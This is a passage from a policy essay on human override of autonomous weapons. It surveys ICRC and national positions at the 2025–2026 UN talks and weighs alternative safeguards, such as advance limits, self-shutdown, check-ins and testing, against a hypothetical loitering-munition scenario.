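Their exception covers the weapons whose operators have the least time to use a veto. Those weapons are therefore acceptable mostly because their targets are missiles, which have nobody aboard, and the veto contributes fairly little. Amoroso and Tamburrini come close to admitting this when they warn that faster weapons could leave supervisors with only "the illusion of meaningful human control". If so, removing the veto from a gun that shot only at missiles would be a much smaller moral change than removing it from a drone that hunts vehicles. The gun would still need an off switch in case it malfunctioned.

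They also describe how human control was added to the Brimstone, a British missile that originally searched for its own targets inside an area the operator had marked out. The original version did not meet the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select the target with a laser. These rules may have been stricter than the law, but they show that at least one military thought a bounded search area was not enough in a place with many civilians.

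The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) puts more emphasis on what a weapon may attack than on who can stop it. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier can surrender at any moment, so losing the power to call off an attack matters most with weapons that target people.

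The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It would exclude, for example, a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians. An operator with an override might notice that change, but a tank is unlikely to become a civilian object during a drone's flight, so restricting the targets reduces the need for an override. An ambulance that the software mistakes for a tank would still be in danger. The working paper doesn't ask for a veto, but according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an earlier ICRC proposal required human supervision and a veto for the autonomous weapons it would permit.

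### What states have said about the power to stop

At the UN, China has been unusually explicit about the override. Its papers list five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, one of which is that nobody can terminate its operation once it has started. The others are lethality, a complete absence of human control, indiscriminate effects and the ability to evolve unexpectedly through learning. In 2022 China added that acceptable weapons are those people can suspend at any time.

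This sounds stricter than American policy, but it may not be if a weapon must have all five marks to be unacceptable. Under that reading, a drone that nobody can stop would not count as unacceptable as long as it didn't learn during its missions. The papers also leave a large gap between weapons that people can suspend at any time and weapons that have all five marks. Many weapons fall into that gap, including any missile that its crew cannot call back.

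The United States does not treat the power to stop a weapon as a general legal requirement. Its directive requires appropriate human judgement but also covers weapons that nobody can override. Like Russia, it has resisted a new treaty, arguing that existing law is enough. That argument is reasonable for responsibility, because Schmitt and Thurnher have shown that the people who launch a weapon can already be held legally responsible. It is weaker for procurement, because existing law barely addresses a state that never buys the version with an override.

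The UN expert group negotiated from 2024 to 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Its December 2025 draft listed several measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. One was to ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Under this wording, a drone set to destroy itself after an hour would need no stop command. Even the stronger option only lets people deactivate the weapon, so the draft did not include a veto over a particular attack.

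Delegations were still changing the text in the final week, so the December wording isn't a reliable guide to what they adopted. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September 2026, one day before the group adopted its report by consensus. At a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

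According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained on the last day that the agreed description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon "is capable of" doing. An operator's ability to override a gun therefore does not by itself exclude the gun from the description. The chair also distinguished a category of targets, such as tanks in general, from a particular formation that people have identified themselves. This resembles the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and has the same weakness, because the formation may scatter after launch.

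States agreed that human control was needed partly because they could interpret it differently. Türkiye put on record that the text should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide its form and methods. On that view, a state could presumably decide that monitoring was enough.

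In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control or accountability. The members instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

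The 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A rule requiring an override would therefore need the agreement of both Russia and the United States.

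## Safeguards proposed in the override's place

A military that gives up the override can still restrict a weapon before launch, build it to stop itself, or have it check with a person at a planned moment. How well these safeguards replace the override depends on whether the aim is to catch failures, supply judgement the machine lacks, or keep someone answerable.

Suppose a commander releases a loitering munition for 30 minutes over a circle with a radius of 5 km, to find and destroy air-defence radars. Like the Harpy, the munition matches radio emissions against a library of enemy radars. Before launch, the commander's staff check recent images and see no civilians near the likely radar sites. Twelve minutes into the flight, a convoy of three ambulances stops beside a radar that is switched off. Six minutes later the radar's crew switches it on, and the munition, 2 km away, matches its signal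 and turns to attack.

A commander who could see the ambulances would probably call off the attack or wait for them to leave, even though the radar is a lawful target and the munition is working correctly. The basic munition has no camera and no link to an operator, so some of the safeguards below would require the designers to add one or both.

### Limits set before launch

Advance limits are bounds on targets, area and duration that people set before they activate the weapon. They let a commander exercise judgement early, and they leave a record of what the commander approved. They also cap the damage from some failures, since a munition that can fly for only 30 minutes cannot attack anything after that.

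None of the limits protects the convoy, because the radar is in the library and inside the circle, and the attack comes 18 minutes into a 30-minute flight. A rule against attacking anything within 200 metres of an ambulance would have helped only if someone had thought of it and the munition could recognise an ambulance. Excluding the area around the main road might also have worked, and wouldn't have required a camera.

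Someone also has to decide whether a weapon's limits are tight enough. Cook (2019), in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes a test for lawyers and officials who review new weapons. Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, would have them consider three factors:

- Time: how long the weapon might go on attacking after people lose the power to abort or divert it.
- Geography: how large the area is, and what is in it.
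- Discernment: how well the weapon can judge a target and its surroundings before attacking.

Reviewers would weigh the factors together, so a weapon that does badly on one or two must do well on the rest. An anti-personnel mine does very badly on time, because it may explode decades later, and on discernment, because it cannot distinguish a soldier from a child or an animal. It does better on geography if it lies somewhere civilians cannot go, such as the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The AMRAAM, an American radar-guided air-to-air missile, does well on all three because it flies for only a few minutes, thousands of feet up, towards a target someone has already picked.

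The munition in the example would get a mixed result. Its thirty-minute search is much shorter than the two and a half hours Cook gives for the Harpy. The circle covers about 79 square kilometres, which matters far more in a suburb than in a desert. The munition is good at recognising radars but has no information about what is beside them. In a thinly populated area, it might pass because of the other two factors without the ambulances being any safer.

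Cook admits that the test leaves a large grey area, which states would probably exploit, but replies that the law of war already relies on equally loose comparisons, such as weighing military gain against harm to civilians. That is a reasonable defence of the test as law, but it doesn't make the test a substitute for the override, because reviewers apply it to a type of weapon long before anyone knows where a convoy will stop.

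The test also gives designers a reason to keep an abort function. If an operator can stop a munition flying at 40 metres per second until it is 200 metres from the radar, the time without human control falls from 30 minutes to 5 seconds.

### Weapons that stop themselves

An automatic shutdown ends an attack or disarms the weapon when the weapon passes a limit or loses its link. The US Department of Defense already has a rule of this kind: autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete engagements within the time, area and other constraints that their commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 wording, as quoted in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), mentioned only time. The 2023 revision added area and the other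 constraints.

A weapon without a link can't request human input, so the rule amounts to automatic shutdown. If the munition has found nothing after 30 minutes, it must shut down, but nothing triggers the rule at 18 minutes. The munition can act only on constraints that someone has put into its software and that its sensors can check, even though a lawyer could argue that the attack falls outside the commander's constraints because the commander never intended to endanger ambulances.

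Shutdown limits can also fail if a munition uses satellite navigation to stay inside its circle, because an enemy may lead it outside by feeding it false signals. If it calculates its position as 3 km west of where it really is, the circle has in effect moved 3 km east. A timer is much harder to fool, so a short flight is a more dependable limit than a small area.

If the designers gave the munition a link and programmed it to break off when the link failed, jamming in the first 18 minutes would save the ambulances by accident, but it would also save the radar. The designers could instead let a jammed munition continue only against a radar that a person had already approved. The convoy would then be safe unless someone had approved that radar before the ambulances arrived.

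Automatic halts respond to the weapon's behaviour instead of its limits. A gun might stop if it fired at an unusual number of targets in a minute, or if it fired while the ship's other radars showed nothing. The halts are meant to catch failures, especially a run of errors too fast for a person to interrupt.

Stock exchanges use a similar safeguard. Cook describes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. American regulators then had exchanges pause trading in a share whose price moved too far within five minutes. Pausing a ship's gun during a missile raid is more dangerous than briefly delaying investors, because the ship may be lost.

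But a real raid is also abnormal. If the gun halts after three engagements in 10 seconds, a fault can destroy at most three friendly aircraft before someone checks. If eight missiles arrive together, however, the gun will stop with five still to engage. Raising the threshold to ten would let the gun engage all eight, but would also let a fault destroy ten aircraft. An enemy who learned the threshold could send cheap decoys to trigger the halt just before the real attack.

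Checking the gun against another sensor avoids much of this trade-off. A rule requiring confirmation from a separate radar might have prevented the Patriot launch at a false ballistic missile in 2003. But the rule could also block a launch at a real missile if the second radar missed it.

A halt would not protect the convoy, because the munition attacks once and destroys itself, leaving no pattern to interrupt. Even in a group of 20, the software would not distinguish the strike beside the ambulances from any other strike on a radar.

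### Bringing a person back in

Designers can also plan points at which a person re-enters the decision. In the CNAS paper, Work describes intermediate steps at which a controller reviews the weapon's status and decides whether to stop it, let it continue or change the plan. Work recommends these reviews "when feasible and valuable" but opposes requiring live supervision of every step. One American cluster weapon releases 40 small munitions that each find and attack a vehicle within seconds, so watching each one would take 40 operators. Work warns that a general requirement could lead commanders to use unguided weapons instead, which might kill more civilians.

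The example is a good argument against supervising those 40 munitions, which search an area of about 460 by 150 metres around vehicles a person has already chosen. It is a much weaker argument against supervising the radar hunter, which flies for half an hour and attacks once.

For the convoy, the timing of the check matters most. After 15 minutes, the munition has found nothing and the radar is still switched off, so a report at that point gives the operator no reason to look at the radar. If the munition reports when it has found a target, and sends a picture, the operator can see the ambulances. The designers would then have to choose whether the munition needs the operator's consent to strike or strikes unless the operator vetoes it. Either way, the check that works best for the convoy is a form of the human control that monitoring was supposed to replace.

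The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp, argues for keeping "reentry" paths that let a person take control in the rare case that the data do not cover, as Petrov did with the false missile warning in 1983. Jensen and Sharp hold this view even though they expect states to field, probably lawfully, weapons that run without people in the loop and process information faster and more accurately than people do.

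Their other reason is command responsibility. They hold that commanders cannot be responsible for what an errant weapon does if they cannot at least turn it off. This goes too far if it means that a commander who sends a dangerous weapon into a town is blameless, since the commander still decided to launch it. The argument is more convincing for what happens after launch, because a commander who learns that a munition is attacking the wrong vehicles can have a duty to stop it only if there is a way to do so.

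Jensen and Sharp also see that people will hesitate to contradict a machine that is usually right, and they want states to encourage intervention. But they would penalise people whose unjustified interventions cause harm, unless those people acted reasonably on what they knew. These aims conflict somewhat, because an operator who already doubts their own judgement will hesitate more if a mistaken stop could lead to an investigation. Doing nothing is safer for the operator unless it carries a similar risk.

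### A minimum of five seconds

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a law setting a five-second minimum for human decisions. Commanders who waived the rule would have to notify Congress, much as the government already does for covert action and some cyber operations. The law would exclude time-critical defensive systems.

The proposal excludes fast defensive weapons, which are the cases the argument from speed is based on. It therefore accepts the argument for those weapons and is meant only to stop militaries from extending it to others.

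Many of the remaining weapons already allow more than five seconds. The munition in the example takes 45 seconds to fly from 2 km away to the point where it can no longer break off. The rule would matter more for a small drone that recognises a vehicle only from 150 metres away. At 40 metres per second, it would hit the vehicle in less than 4 seconds, so its designers would have to give it a better camera or make it circle before attacking.

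Five seconds is also very short. ARI calls it the lower end of the range in which human judgement is possible, and says that training and clear displays must accompany it. But the same paper says that when an engagement lasts 10 seconds or less, an operator cannot understand a recommendation and override it in time. If that is right, a five-second minimum is too short for an operator to do both. Under the illustrative response times used earlier, an operator would respond within five seconds only about 36% of the time.

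The rule's effect also depends on what the weapon does when the five seconds run out. ARI wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which suggests that the weapon would wait for approval. Elsewhere it describes the five seconds as a chance to intervene, which suggests that the weapon would fire if nobody objected. Congress would have to choose between the two, since a slow operator would lose a target if the weapon waited, and the ambulances may be hit if it fired.

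The proposal may improve accountability more than the operator's judgement. At present, a person's role can shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Under the proposal, a commander who wanted a faster weapon would have to sign a waiver and tell Congress. The effect would depend on how freely commanders used these waivers.

### Testing before use

Testing is mainly meant to catch failures before the weapon reaches a battlefield. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including analysis of unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system. Testers must confirm that people can quickly reprogram any AI the weapon uses and, after software changes, that critical safety features still work. The level of risk must be acceptable given the mission, but the department says explicitly that it need not be the lowest possible.

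Ruling out rare errors takes many tests. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing that it makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 attacks would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and the trials would have to resemble real attacks.

Random trials may not include the dangerous case. If ambulances are beside the radar in one attack out of 500, 100 realistic trials have an 18% chance of including such a scene. Testers could park an ambulance beside a radar on purpose, but they would have to think of it first. Even then, the test would only reveal the problem. To fix it, someone would have to add a camera or restrict where commanders use the munition.

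Results from one place may also not apply in another. ARI gives the example of the Pentagon's Maven software, whose image recognition was trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. ARI wants suppliers to certify each AI system before they win a contract, with a document that lists its known failures and unsuitable uses. Such a document could have helped the convoy, because a commander who read that the munition could not detect vehicles near a radar might have chosen a different weapon for an area with a busy road.

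These safeguards require capable testers and enough time. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft bill would have the Pentagon's operational test office check these weapons, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could help testers find cases they had not imagined. Gallego warns that a foreign adversary could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause incidents. A test against a cooperative target would not reveal that weakness.

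### The same convoy with a working abort

If the designers add a camera, a link and an abort command, the operator sees the ambulances when the munition turns towards the radar and has 43 seconds to stop it, after allowing for the link's delay.

| Safeguard | Does it save the convoy? | What must someone have foreseen? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target, area and duration | No | That vehicles might stop beside a radar |
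| Shutdown after 30 minutes | No | How soon the scene might change |
| Shutdown when the link fails | Only if the link happens to fail in time | Nothing about the convoy |
| Halt after abnormal firing | No | What a fault would look like |
| Check-in after 15 minutes | Probably not | When the danger would arise |
| Check-in on finding a target | Yes, if the operator sees the ambulances and responds correctly | Nothing about the convoy |
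| Five-second minimum | Possibly, with a camera and a link | Nothing about the convoy |
| Testing | Only if it leads to a change in the weapon or its use | That vehicles might stop beside a radar |
| Working abort | Yes, if the operator sees the ambulances and acts in time | Nothing about the convoy |

With the earlier illustrative figures, an operator has a 70% chance of noticing the problem and an 80% chance of then judging it correctly. Forty-three seconds is almost always long enough to act, so the abort would save the convoy about 56% of the time, or 28% if the enemy jammed the link in half of all attacks. An abort without a camera would be almost useless, because the operator would know only that the munition had found a radar.

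Software might do better than the operator against dangers that someone had foreseen. A munition that recognised ambulances 95% of the time and always held back when it did would protect more convoys than an operator who succeeded 56% of the time, and jamming would not affect it. But that software would not protect a school bus or surrendering soldiers unless someone had prepared it for them too. An operator could recognise any of these without a rule written in advance. A sensible design would therefore use advance limits for the dangers people can predict and keep the operator's abort for the rest.

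### Whether limits can be tight enough

The convoy is the kind of change after launch that makes control beforehand weaker than control during the attack.

Defenders of advance control reply that a commander can set limits so tight that such changes almost never happen. In the CNAS paper, Work expects a weapon that finishes an attack alone to stay within authorised limits on time and space. The Captor mine is a good example. It waited in deep water where there were no civilian objects, ignored surface ships, and lay in minefields that friendly submarines knew to avoid, so an operator watching it would have had very little to add.

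Tighter limits would help on land too. The number of unexpected events a weapon might encounter is roughly proportional to the area it searches times the time it spends there. Cutting the munition's search radius from 5 km to 1 km reduces the area 25-fold, and cutting its flight from 30 minutes to 6 reduces the time fivefold. Together these changes would make an unexpected event about 125 times less likely.

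Tight limits on the search area may keep the munition from finding its target. A mobile radar driving at 30 km/h can be 5 km away ten minutes after the last sighting. A circle with a radius of 1 km is large enough only if the sighting is less than two minutes old when the munition arrives. A commander with information that fresh could often choose the particular radar and would have little need for a weapon that searches. Tight limits are therefore easier to accept for stationary targets than for moving ones, but moving targets are a large part of the reason for building such weapons.

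The Pentagon faced this choice with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition it developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers. According to CNAS, it could fly up to 70 miles and search an area of 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres), and it would attack only targets that matched its library. It passed its tests, but officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with larger search areas or longer flights.

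The decision is evidence that the American military is careful, as Work says, but it is also evidence against treating advance control as equal to an override. The weapon had a list of approved targets and a bounded search area, and it had been tested successfully, but the officials still did not trust it. According to Work, a data link could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.
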